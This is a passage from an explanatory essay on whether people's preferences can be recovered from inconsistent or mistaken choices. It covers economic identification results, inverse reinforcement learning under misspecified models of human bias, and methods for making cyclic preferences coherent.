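Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, work out when this kind of calculation has a single answer. We must be able to pair each type of person with a different option that this type might choose. Here we can pair attentive customers with curry and hurried ones with soup. With a third type, two dishes would not be enough. When there is more than one way to pair them, the calculation can still fail by coincidence, for instance if both types order curry equally often.

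The café calculation relied on knowing how often hurried customers order curry. Kops and colleagues show that watching the same people on several occasions can also identify such frequencies, under further conditions. But we also assumed that everyone prefers curry. If the hurried customers liked both dishes equally, the sales would be the same and nobody would have made a mistake.

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study people who decide how much to find out before they choose. Finding out takes effort, so they rely partly on what they expect. In the standard model, the odds of choosing A over B are

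(A's usual share ÷ B's usual share) × exp((value of A − value of B) / λ)

where λ is the cost of information. Suppose a commuter takes the train on 80% of days and the bus on 20%. Today the bus would be better, by enough to halve the odds that she takes the train. They fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, so there is still a two-thirds chance that she takes the train. An observer who ignored her expectations would think that the train was better today.

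Kristensen and Zhu find that, with enough variation in observable circumstances, an economist can identify how those circumstances affect the value of each option, even without knowing what people expected and even if their expectations were wrong. Identifying the expectations themselves is harder. The economist can do it if there are no hidden differences between people, but otherwise has to assume that what people expect is not too far from what happens.

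The commuter would have preferred the bus if she had known, so taking the train was a mistake. Not checking may still have been sensible, because checking every morning could take more effort than it saved. In that case, telling her about the bus would help her, but making her read the timetable every day might not.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Most of these methods try to recover the preferences a person would act on if she paid attention, knew the facts and reasoned well. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this "preference purification". They argued that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists try to find out what the inner agent wants, but psychologists have given them no reason to think there is an inner agent with consistent preferences.

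Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the display. Economists would usually say that the order of the display shouldn't matter, and that Joe would have a stable preference if he reasoned properly. Infante and colleagues ask us to imagine that Joe has perfect knowledge, attention and self-control. He might still want the cake more when it is at the front, because it looks more tempting there. If so, it is hard to say what error he has made.

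They accept that people make mistakes. If Joe takes what he thinks is carrot cake and it turns out to be coffee, better information would correct him, with no need to posit an inner agent. They object to assuming that a consistent ordering will remain once we remove all such errors. The objection therefore applies more strongly to Masatlioglu and colleagues, who assume that Priya has a complete ranking of the dishes, than to Bernheim and Rangel, who can leave some of them unranked.

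Hausman replied that economists can correct for errors without believing in an inner rational agent. In his view, preferences matter to policy mainly because they are evidence of what is good for people. If Joe's choice depends on where the cake is, it is poor evidence of what is good for him, and an economist can look for better evidence without supposing that part of Joe already has the answer.

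Bernheim has also defended the approach, arguing that people often form a judgement when they have to choose, rather than consult a preference they already had. An economist can respect that judgement as long as the person understood what she was choosing between. On this account, Joe makes no mistake in either cafeteria, and we should say only that neither dessert is clearly better for him. This answers much of the objection, but it means giving up on finding one true preference behind every inconsistent choice.

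The revision experiments give each side some support. Most people change their choices when they see that they have broken transitivity, so they do seem to want something like the consistency economists ascribe to them. But wanting to be consistent doesn't show that they had a consistent ordering all along. The stamp collector might settle on a ranking only when someone points out her cycle.

Sugden thinks economists should stop trying to find out what people would want if they made no mistakes, and should instead value people's opportunities to get whatever they might turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. This avoids having to decide whether Joe really prefers cake, and it gives nobody an excuse to overrule him. It is less helpful for Priya, because adding a burger to a menu of soup and curry gives her one more opportunity but also makes her miss the dish she likes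 best.

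## Can computer models of biased reasoning recover what a person wants?

Economists' methods for separating mistakes from preferences mostly deal with one kind of mistake at a time. Computer scientists have tried a more general approach. They write a program that chooses as a person would, mistakes included, and then search for the preferences that would make the program do what the person did. The preferences they find depend heavily on how well the program describes the person's mistakes.

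### Random mistakes

Most of this work starts from a model in which people usually choose well and make random errors. The probability that someone picks an option is proportional to

exp(β × the option's expected utility)

Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, after a similar formula in physics. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. If β is 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she picks it almost every time. Cao and colleagues' agent, which went left three times as often as right, followed the same formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the formula's practical appeal but argues that researchers rely on it too much. For one thing, it implies that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the other two, which the experiments with decoys contradict.

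A bigger problem is that many mistakes aren't random. Suppose Rosa has lunch at a doughnut shop on 20 days out of 30 and at a vegetarian café on the other ten. With β set to 1, the model fits her choices best when the doughnut shop's utility is higher than the café's by ln 2, or about 0.69. Her choices are about 1,000 times as probable under these utilities as they would be if the two were swapped.

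But perhaps Rosa would rather eat at the café and can't resist doughnuts once she smells them, and on those 20 days her errands took her past the shop. Then the observer has her preference backwards and counts her ten lunches at the café as the mistakes. Random errors would tend to cancel out over time, but Rosa's all favour doughnuts, so more data make the problem worse. After 300 days in the same proportions, the odds in favour of the wrong answer are about 10³⁰ to 1. Assuming that she chooses less reliably doesn't help, because with β at 0.1 the observer would still conclude that doughnuts are better, by 6.9.

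### Temptation and closed restaurants

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added temptation and false beliefs to the model. They represented temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Unlike exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting can change which of two rewards looks better as the agent moves the same number of steps closer to both.

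For example, let k be 1, and suppose Rosa values a doughnut at 6 and lunch at the café at 14. The nearest doughnut shop is 3 steps away. The café is 6 steps away in another direction, and the route to it passes a second branch of the doughnut shop after 4 steps.

| Where Rosa is | Value of the nearest doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | 14 ÷ 7 = 2 |
| At the door of the second branch | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 | 14 ÷ 3 = 4.7 |

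Rosa sets out for the café and ends up eating a doughnut. Evans and colleagues call an agent like her naive, because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has the same tastes but knows that she would choose the doughnut at the second branch. She takes an 8-step detour around that branch, because a café at that distance is worth 14 ÷ 9 = 1.56 to her, slightly more than the nearest doughnut.

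An observer can infer Rosa's preferences from her walk. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer shop. If she is naive and k is 1, lunch at the café must be worth more than 1.75 times as much to her as a doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for the café. It must also be worth less than 3 times as much, or she would have walked past the second branch.

Evans and colleagues' program considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise, and uses Bayes' rule to give each a probability:

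P(explanation | walk) ∝ P(walk | explanation) × P(explanation)

A false belief may also explain Beth's route. If there is a closed noodle shop on her detour, she may have gone there for noodles, thinking it was open, and then settled for the café. A single walk often fits several explanations, so the program gives a range of answers with their probabilities.

The researchers compared these answers with people's judgements. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them two earlier trips to the café. These people gave the highest ratings to the explanations that a walker like Rosa had given in to temptation and that one like Beth had avoided it. Another 71 people, who had no such information, wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned false beliefs or a preference for one branch, and the program's three most likely kinds of explanation matched theirs.

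Finally, 50 people saw three walks by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 people (54%) thought so too. A model without time inconsistency would have implied a preference for doughnuts. This result is weak evidence that the program reproduces human judgements, because we would expect about the same split if everyone had tossed a coin. Even close agreement would show only that the program's assumptions about walkers match people's. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human judgement.

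### Learning the bias from data

A program like this can only find biases that its designers have thought of. Suppose a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, wrongly expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer whose model of bias includes only temptation might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

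In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used this example to explain why they didn't want to choose a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to turn rewards into actions as a demonstrator would, then used it to infer rewards from actions.

The twelve demonstrators were simulated agents in 14 × 14 grids. Each grid had seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal, and two discounted hyperbolically, like Rosa and Beth. One looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. The other six were copies of these with Boltzmann noise added. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

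| How the observer modelled the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumed an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumed a Boltzmann-rational one | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learned the bias from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that learned bias and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |
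| The same, without the optimal starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation with no allowance for the biases | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming either standard model. But of the two successful versions, one needed examples in which the rewards were already known, and the other needed to start from the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Without either, the network learned almost nothing useful. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, the data were consistent with demonstrators seeking either high rewards or low ones.

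Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning the bias was smaller than the loss from using a network, which plans only approximately. This is true of the demonstrators without noise. The exact calculation did well even with the biased ones, perhaps because most of them eventually reached the best squares. With the noisy demonstrators, the learned models did far better than the exact calculation, although an exact calculation that allowed for noise might have caught up. Real people are noisy too, so the results seem a little more favourable to learning than the paper's conclusion suggests.

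### When a bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an agent's biases can make its preferences easier to infer, provided that the observer knows about them.

Suppose a grid contains a distant reward worth 4 and a nearby one worth either 1 or nothing. A perfectly rational agent goes to the distant reward in either case, so an observer can't tell from its path what the nearby one is worth. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearby reward if it is worth anything. An observer who knows that this agent is short-sighted can therefore infer the nearby reward's value from its path.

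Chan and colleagues found the same effect with a simulated driver that had one of four sets of preferences. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two other cars whichever preferences it had. When it planned three steps ahead, it went off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed. The far-sighted driver's behaviour gave 0.3% of the information needed to identify its preferences, while the short-sighted driver's gave 50%. In a further test with small random environments, every bias they tried except a distorted view of gains and losses made preferences easier to infer at one or more strengths.

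Chan and colleagues found that when an observer assumed Boltzmann rationality but the agent had a different bias, the observer could end up with worse beliefs about what the agent wanted than if it had ignored the agent's behaviour. For instance, a short-sighted agent may go to a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. A Boltzmann observer would conclude that the nearby reward was about as good as the distant one. An observer that knew roughly what kind of bias the agent had often did better than the Boltzmann observer, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

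All of these agents were simulated, because researchers can't check whether a method correctly infers what real people want unless they already know what those people want. If they learn this from people's behaviour or statements, they have to make assumptions about biases, and any errors in those assumptions will affect the test.

### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error about what she wants. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that the resulting error is sometimes small and sometimes large.

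Suppose a woman can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. She likes low settings, but very occasionally a quirk makes her choose a setting extremely close to 0.9. An observer who doesn't know about the quirk has an almost perfect model of her. But if the only choice he sees is one near 0.9, he will conclude that she likes high settings. Hong and colleagues proved that if the actions are continuous, a case like this exists for any set of observed choices. They point out that such cases are contrived, because the quirk has to affect exactly the choices the observer sees.

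They then proved a more encouraging result under a condition called strong log-concavity:

expected error about preferences ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

Here the error about preferences is a squared distance between the inferred and true values, and the model's error is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c is larger when the evidence distinguishes more sharply between similar preferences. Halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the error about preferences. The condition implies that if raising a reward makes some action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, even though it sounds natural.

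They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program had to infer from this behaviour where the pad was. As the researchers made the program's model of the players more accurate, its estimates improved, and small errors in the model never led to very large errors in the estimates. However, the pad's position was a single number, and the program already knew everything else about the players' goal.

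Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed the reward function to be anything and asked which errors in the model would be completely harmless. If the observer only needs to know which policies are best for the person, many errors in the Boltzmann model are harmless, as long as in every situation she is more likely to take the best action than any other. Rosa doesn't meet this condition outside the doughnut shop, where the best action is to walk on but she usually goes in.

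If the observer needs to know how the person ranks all policies, including ones that aren't optimal, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of β. Suppose a cyclist takes the faster road 90% of the time at every junction, whether it saves her one minute or ten. A Boltzmann observer correctly identifies the road she prefers at each junction. But in his model, odds of 9 to 1 always imply a difference in value of ln 9 ÷ β, so he thinks she cares equally about saving one minute and saving ten. If roadworks had to close all but one of the faster roads, he wouldn't know which to keep open for her.

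The model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no errors. None of the standard models can tolerate a wrong discount factor, and the mouse with the running wheel shows why. The extra rewards in that example cancel out at a discount factor of 0.9, so an observer who assumes 0.9 can't rule them out. If the mouse's discount factor is really 0.5, stepping onto the wheel earns 9 and the losses for staying there total only 1, so getting on and staying seems to be worth 8. A helper who believed in these rewards might put the mouse on the wheel and leave it there, even if the mouse had no interest in wheels.

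These results treat any difference, however small, in the best policies or the ranking as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the distance between two reward functions, which is zero if they rank all policies the same way. They still concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

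They also criticised the measure that Hong and colleagues had used. Two reward functions that differ only in scale can be far apart on it. It also puts two people with opposite preferences very close together if one values two outcomes at 0.01 and 0 and the other values them at 0 and 0.01. A small error on this measure is therefore not always safe.

The observer can also be wrong about what the person was able to choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who has no real chance to judge a cheaper product on its merits. An observer who thinks she compared the two products fairly will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, much as Priya seemed to prefer burgers to the curry she hadn't noticed. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst one available to someone with her real preferences, so the observer infers the opposite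 preferences. But the paper also finds that some errors about people's options do much less harm than others, so a designer who isn't sure what people can choose may be able to err in the safer direction.

### Good use of a limited mind

Researchers can try to derive biases from the limits of human thinking instead of listing them one by one. This approach, called resource rationality, explains many apparently irrational choices as good uses of limited time, memory and attention. Tan and colleagues give the example of habits, which save people from planning everything they do.

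The driver who turned towards her office on a Saturday may have had a good habit. Suppose she passes that junction 300 times a year, ten of them on the way to the beach. If thinking about where to turn takes 1 unit of effort, doing it every time takes 300 units a year. Following her habit takes no effort but sends her the wrong way on five of the beach trips. If each wrong turn is as bad as 20 units of effort, the five together are as bad as 100, so the habit is better than thinking every time.

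She preferred the beach to the office that Saturday, so her wrong turn was still a mistake, although it came from a sensible procedure. An observer who understands this can predict her wrong turns without concluding that she prefers the office. A navigation system can check her destination very easily, so its designers have no reason to make it copy her habit.

Resource rationality is less useful if we infer the effort of thinking from the mistakes that effort is meant to explain. Suppose the driver loses 100 units with each wrong turn. She now loses 500 a year through her habit, so she would do better to think. But we could still call the habit optimal by supposing that she loses 2 units each time she thinks, or 600 a year. If we do this for every mistake, we are much like an observer who explains every mistake as a strange taste.

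We therefore need separate evidence about how much effort the driver's thinking takes. If her mistakes come from saving effort, she should make fewer of them when they matter more, or when a sign reminds her to think. Preference reversals don't seem to fit this pattern, since Grether and Plott's subjects reversed their preferences more often when real money was at stake. And some mistakes have little to do with effort. The American visitors who look left before crossing a British road would find it just as easy to look right if they remembered to.

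Tan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may help where simplicity fails to identify people's preferences. It seems to rule out the reversed explanation, in which someone works skilfully to get what she least wants, because that would be a terrible use of her resources. But it does this by assuming that people try to get what they want, so it is one of the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann said we need. It also leaves harder cases unresolved. If the driver rarely goes to the beach, she may not like it much, or she may like it but find the trip tiring to plan. Tan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to choices people make after longer thought, which might help if she sometimes has time to plan.

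### Are people approximate maximisers at all?

Tan and colleagues object more broadly that people don't always have a utility function to maximise, even approximately. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where she would risk severe poverty and a secure one where she would have no political freedom. She may be unable to rank them because the considerations are so different.

A Boltzmann model cannot represent this. If she leans towards each country half the time, an observer using it will conclude that she values them equally. A small improvement to one should then make her lean towards that country more often, so he offers her an extra £1,000 a year in the secure country. If she is still just as torn, he has to conclude that £1,000 means almost nothing to her, even though she would drive across town to save £10.

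Tan and colleagues also think that preferences are a poor place to start, because people construct them from reasons and values. Two people may choose the same job, one because it helps others and the other because it is well paid. If the salary falls, the second is likely to leave, but we couldn't predict this from knowing only that both preferred the job to the alternatives. Tan and colleagues therefore propose modelling decisions in three steps, in which people evaluate each option by standards such as how helpful or interesting it is, weigh those evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then decide.

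A utility function can already include helpfulness and pay as separate features. Tan and colleagues accept this as a first step but doubt that it goes far enough. Judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do, which is much harder than looking up a salary. Adding up the features also assumes that people would always trade one value for another at some rate.

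They do recognise that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and they want any replacement to be compact too.

The three-step model also gives the observer more to identify. Someone who turns down a well-paid job may not care about money, may care about it but give more weight to her free time, or may have thought the decision through badly. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people's decisions may not contain enough information to infer the values behind them. They suggest combining the model with what language models have learned from text about how people use words such as "helpful".

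## Is there one best coherent version of incoherent preferences?

Even if we could model someone's mistakes perfectly, her preferences might still conflict. Suppose the stamp collector is attentive, knows all the facts and stands by every one of her trades. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay up to 30 cents to swap B for A, 20 cents to swap C for B, and 10 cents to swap A for C. No utility function over the stamps fits all three preferences. A helper who buys stamps for her could look for the consistent preferences closest to hers, but he would have to decide how to measure closeness.

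### Two ways to break a cycle

One method is to give each stamp a utility so that the differences come as close as possible to the strengths. With least squares, the helper minimises

(u(A) − u(B) − 3)² + (u(B) − u(C) − 2)² + (u(C) − u(A) − 1)²

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, show that this splits any set of pairwise comparisons into a part that comes from utilities and a part that only goes round in circles. Mathematicians call the split a Hodge decomposition. When the data cover every pair, each option's utility is the sum of its net strengths against the others, divided by the number of options:

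u(A) = (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3

u(B) = (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3

u(C) = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3

| Comparison | Strength | Difference in utility | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The remainder is a cycle of strength 2, and B and C tie. The cycle accounts for all the money a dealer could make by taking her round once, because differences in utility cancel out over a full circle. He could charge her 60 cents, or three times 20 cents.

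The other method is to drop the weakest preference. If the helper ignores her preference for C over A, the remaining preferences rank A over B over C. This ranking contradicts only a preference of strength 1, while every other ranking contradicts preferences with a total strength of at least 2.

Both methods put A first, but they disagree about B and C, which matters if the shop has run out of A. Under the least-squares utilities, the helper should prefer C plus one cent over B, although the collector would pay 20 cents to have B instead of C. If the helper deletes the weakest link, he should buy B.

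The helper can't tell from her answers which method to use. Least squares treats each answer as 20 cents too high. Deletion treats two answers as right and discards the third. If she values A over B by 30 cents and B over C by 20 cents, she should value A over C by 50 cents, so her answer that C is better than A by 10 cents is off by 60 cents. If he instead keeps her other two answers and changes the one about A and B, she would value B over A by 30 cents, and her original answer would again be off by 60 cents. The same is true if he changes only the answer about B and C. Discarding her preference for C over A is therefore the smallest change only if he measures a change by how strong the discarded preference was, and not by how far he has to move it.

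Minimising the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors doesn't help either. The minimum is 6, and each of the six rankings of the stamps can achieve it with suitable utilities.

The two methods correspond to well-known ways of combining votes, the Borda count and Kemeny's rule. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem that Saari and Merlin published in 2000, which shows that each rule always ranks the other's first option above the other's last. The two rankings can otherwise differ in any way.

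Least squares has the advantage of showing how much of the data a ranking leaves out. The squared strengths add to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the utilities account for only 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, or 14%. Jiang and colleagues treat a large remainder as a warning that the ranking is unreliable. They don't assume the remainder is noise, since a person who judges options by several criteria can have cyclic preferences without making errors.

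Some preference cycles do little harm. In one of their examples, a group of gourmets may have no consistent ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles. But almost all of them prefer anything in the second set to anything in the first, so the cycles are confined to similar foods. A caterer could safely serve truffles instead of hot dogs without knowing how to rank truffles against caviar.

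### The fewest swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, develop a more principled version of deletion, which also works for menus with more than two options. For each choice, they count how many options on the menu a candidate ranking puts above the one the person took. They average these counts over all her choices and select the ranking with the lowest average. That average is the swaps index:

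min over rankings P of Σ f(M, a) × (number of options in M that P ranks above a)

Here f(M, a) is the share of all her choices in which she faced menu M and took a.

Suppose the collector makes six choices, taking A over B three times, B over C twice and C over A once. The ranking A, B, C needs one swap, while C, A, B needs two and B, C, A needs three. The index is therefore 1/6, and the best ranking is A, B, C, which the helper also got by deleting the weakest link.

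With larger menus, the index also measures how bad a choice was. Apesteguia and Ballester apply it to an experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 each chose from 11 menus. To make one person's choices consistent, we must discard two of them, and for another person we must discard three. But it takes five swaps to make the first person's choices consistent and only three for the second, so the first person is less consistent on this index.

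They prove that seven axioms lead to this index and no other, apart from changes of scale. One axiom requires that the names of the options make no difference. Without it, contradicting some choices can count for more than contradicting others. For example, if contradicting the collector's choice of C over A counted for more than twice as much as contradicting any of her other choices, the best ranking would become C, A, B. The axioms make the index's assumptions explicit, but an observer still has to accept them.

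Apesteguia and Ballester also show that the index gives a person's true ranking, and no other, under two conditions. The data must include every menu, and for any two options, she must choose the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. Several common models of error meet the second condition, including ones in which people misjudge utilities at random or occasionally fail to pick the option they meant to.

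The collector doesn't meet this condition, because she took A more often than B, B more often than C, and C more often than A, so her true ranking would have to be a cycle. Perhaps her one choice of C over A was an accident and she would usually take A, which more trades would reveal. If she kept taking C, we could still calculate the index, but we would have no guarantee that the resulting ranking was hers.

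The ranking also depends on which choices the dealer offers. If he offered C against A four times and she took C each time, ranking A above C would add four swaps. The best ranking would then be C, A, B, even though her dispositions could be the same as before. If he offered each pair equally often and she always chose the same way within each pair, three rankings would tie. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that such ties are rare among all possible sets of frequencies, but many experimenters offer each pair equally often.

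The index can also pick the wrong ranking when someone doesn't notice all her options. For Priya's four lunches, ranking soup first, burger second and curry last needs one swap, and every other ranking needs at least two. But if she was overlooking the curry, this ranking may put her favourite last. Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge that limited attention can violate their condition, and suggest giving different pairs different weights. Lu and Netzer extend the index to shoppers choosing quantities of goods, and likewise find that the condition they need holds in some models but not others.

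### What would she want after reflection?

The helper could instead ask what the collector would want if she knew everything relevant and had thought it through. *Most Minds are Irrational* discusses AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of this idea, coherent extrapolated volition, which starts from what a human mind wants, extends this to a much wider range of outcomes and requires the result to be coherent. The essay suggests that we could make this precise by finding the rational agent nearest to a given person, if we had a good measure of distance.

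It proposes one such measure for preferences. For each item, we count how many others rank above it, treating every item in a cycle as above all the others in that cycle. Each of the collector's stamps then has two above it. In any ranking, one stamp has none above it, one has one and one has two, so the differences from her counts always add up to a distance of 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. All six rankings are therefore equally close to her preferences, including C, B, A, which reverses two of the three. The essay presents this as a good property, and it does avoid breaking the cycle arbitrarily, but the helper can't use the measure to choose a ranking.

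Perhaps he should let her do the reflecting. This works well for the man who drank petrol, because he will end up preferring gin whatever order he learns the facts in. In other cases, the result may depend on the order.

Suppose the collector reviews her preferences one at a time and gives up any that conflicts with those she has already confirmed. If she starts with A over B and B over C, she ends up with the ranking A, B, C. Starting with B over C and C over A gives B, C, A, and starting with C over A and A over B gives C, A, B. No two stamps come in the same order in all three rankings, so if the helper kept only the preferences found in all three, he would keep none.

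She could consider all three preferences at once. She might then give up the weakest, or decide that the stamps are about equally good. But people can't have all their relevant experiences at once. Suppose Ines is deciding whether to live in a city or a village, and tries each for a year. If she goes to the village first, she gets used to the quiet and finds the city unbearable. If she goes to the city first, she gets used to having company and finds the village lonely. Either way, she has lived in both places after two years, but she prefers the one she tried first.

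A defender of idealised preferences could reply that Ines hasn't finished reflecting, and that the effect of the order might wear off if she moved back and forth a few more times. That may well happen, and it would show that she had a stable preference. But if the effect persisted, someone would have to say which order of experiences was the right one, and her preferences couldn't settle that, because they depend on the order.

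### A committee in one head

The collector's cycle might come from several consistent sets of preferences. Suppose she ranks the stamps A, B, C by age; B, C, A by colour; and C, A, B by rarity. If she follows the majority of these rankings, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two rankings to one. If instead she swaps only for a stamp that ranks no lower on any of the three, she keeps whatever stamp she has, and the dealer gets nothing.

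In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) describes people and other systems as committees whose members can veto any change. His example is a person who prefers pizza with mushrooms or pepperoni to plain pizza, and prefers both toppings to one, but won't swap one topping for the other. One member of this person's committee wants mushrooms and the other wants pepperoni. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and the committee accepts a trade only if neither member loses by it.

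Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles among a finite number of options. It can also represent preferences that depend on the past. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. Because the person can't move directly from one to the other, he never has to compare them.

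The argument shows that some committee would make the same choices, not that anyone's brain contains one. Afriat's theorem likewise shows that a utility function fits Nora's choices without showing that she calculates it. Wentworth offers the claim about people as a hypothesis. He would bet that a complete map of a brain would look more like several optimisers negotiating than like a single optimiser, though he thinks neither picture is complete.

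### Do gaps cost anything?

A committee with vetoes has gaps in its preferences. It may refuse to swap mushrooms for pepperoni, or pepperoni for mushrooms, even if paid a cent, whereas someone indifferent between the two would accept either swap for that cent.

Wentworth first thought such gaps were harmless. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), after another researcher, Nate, persuaded him that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative does better by the agent's own preferences. For example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it.

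| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on half of all evenings they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With their vetoes, they never swap. If both give up these vetoes, they still have anchovy half the time, but have pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. John's average utility rises from 1.5 to 2, and David's from 2 to 2.5.

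If the second kind of evening were three times as common as the first, David would lose too much anchovy by giving up his veto completely. They could agree that he gives it up with probability one third, which again leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a similar bargain is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. An agent that makes every such bargain ends up maximising a utility function.

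A critic replied in the comments that the loss comes from the veto rule, not from the gaps. Suppose someone with the pair's combined preferences has mushroom and can see that taking anchovy will let him trade it for pepperoni. He doesn't prefer mushroom to anchovy, so he can make both trades and get the better pizza without filling any gap in advance. If he can't foresee the second trade, he may miss the pepperoni, but only in the way that people miss out by not buying a lottery ticket that turns out to win.

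Wentworth answered that people can plan ahead and still not know which trades they will be offered. The critic replied that someone in that position can treat anchovy as a lottery with some chance of pepperoni. He should take the lottery if he prefers it to mushroom, and otherwise he loses nothing by his own preferences by keeping the mushroom. The critic compared this to choosing between careers in accountancy and music. A small chance of an accountancy job that pays a dollar more need not make music the better choice for someone who is torn between the two.

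The critic seems right that an agent who plans carefully can have gaps in its preferences without choosing anything it prefers less. The bargain still works for agents that follow the veto rule and can commit before they trade. *Why Not Subagents?* also assumes that John and David expect the same offers. If they disagreed about how often each kind of evening would come, they might not find terms they both liked.

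The helper could therefore leave gaps in the collector's preferences without forcing her into bad trades. Apesteguia and Ballester describe a method for this, the transitive core, which Hiroki Nishimura proposed in 2014. It ranks x above y only if x does at least as well as y in comparisons with every other option: whatever y is at least as good as, x must be too, and whatever is at least as good as x must be at least as good as y. The preference for A over B fails this test because B beats C and A doesn't. The other two preferences in the cycle fail in the same way, so the method leaves the three stamps unranked against each other. If there were also a torn stamp D that she liked less than any of them, the method would rank all three above it.

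This keeps the part of her preferences that the cycle doesn't affect. It also discards their strengths, so her willingness to pay 30 cents for A over B counts the same as her willingness to pay 10 cents for C over A. A helper who had to buy her a stamp would know not to buy D, but not which of the other three to choose.

### Tendencies without an ordering

Every proposal so far assumes that the collector has at least a partial ordering of the stamps, which some people doubt. A participant in a LessWrong discussion argued that, beyond a very coarse level of precision, it isn't useful to describe people as pursuing goals and being led astray by biases. In the participant's view, most people spend most days going round in circles, and if that serves a goal, it is a strange one. The participant suggested that we should talk about people's tendencies if we want to predict what they will do. This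 goes further than the earlier complaint that we can't tell signal from noise in people's choices, because on this view there may be no signal.

This is quite plausible for the collector. Three tendencies, each with a price, describe everything we know about her, and a ranking of the stamps would predict her trades less well. If she has these tendencies because she likes swapping, or because each pair of stamps draws her attention to a different feature, the question of which stamp she really likes best may have no answer.

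It is less plausible as a claim about everything people do. A preference for gin explains why a man spits out the petrol and looks for the gin, but a tendency to drink from a certain bottle doesn't. A ranking can also predict choices not yet observed, as Pastor-Bernier and colleagues' curves did for monkeys choosing between drinks. The size of the cyclic part roughly indicates when a ranking will be useful. It is zero for someone whose preference strengths all come from utilities, and 86% of the total for the collector.

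The participant was glad that people are poor optimisers, because strong ones, such as natural selection and large corporations, look monstrous by ordinary moral standards. Another participant replied that the aim was to use optimisation to serve humane values. That requires at least some idea of what to optimise, and in the case of the collector's three stamps there may be no right answer to discover.

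The helper could show her the circle and ask her to settle on a ranking. She might choose A, C, B, a ranking that neither least squares nor deletion would have produced. He could point out that she used to pay 20 cents to have B instead of C. If she understood this and kept to her new ranking, he would have little reason to buy her B.
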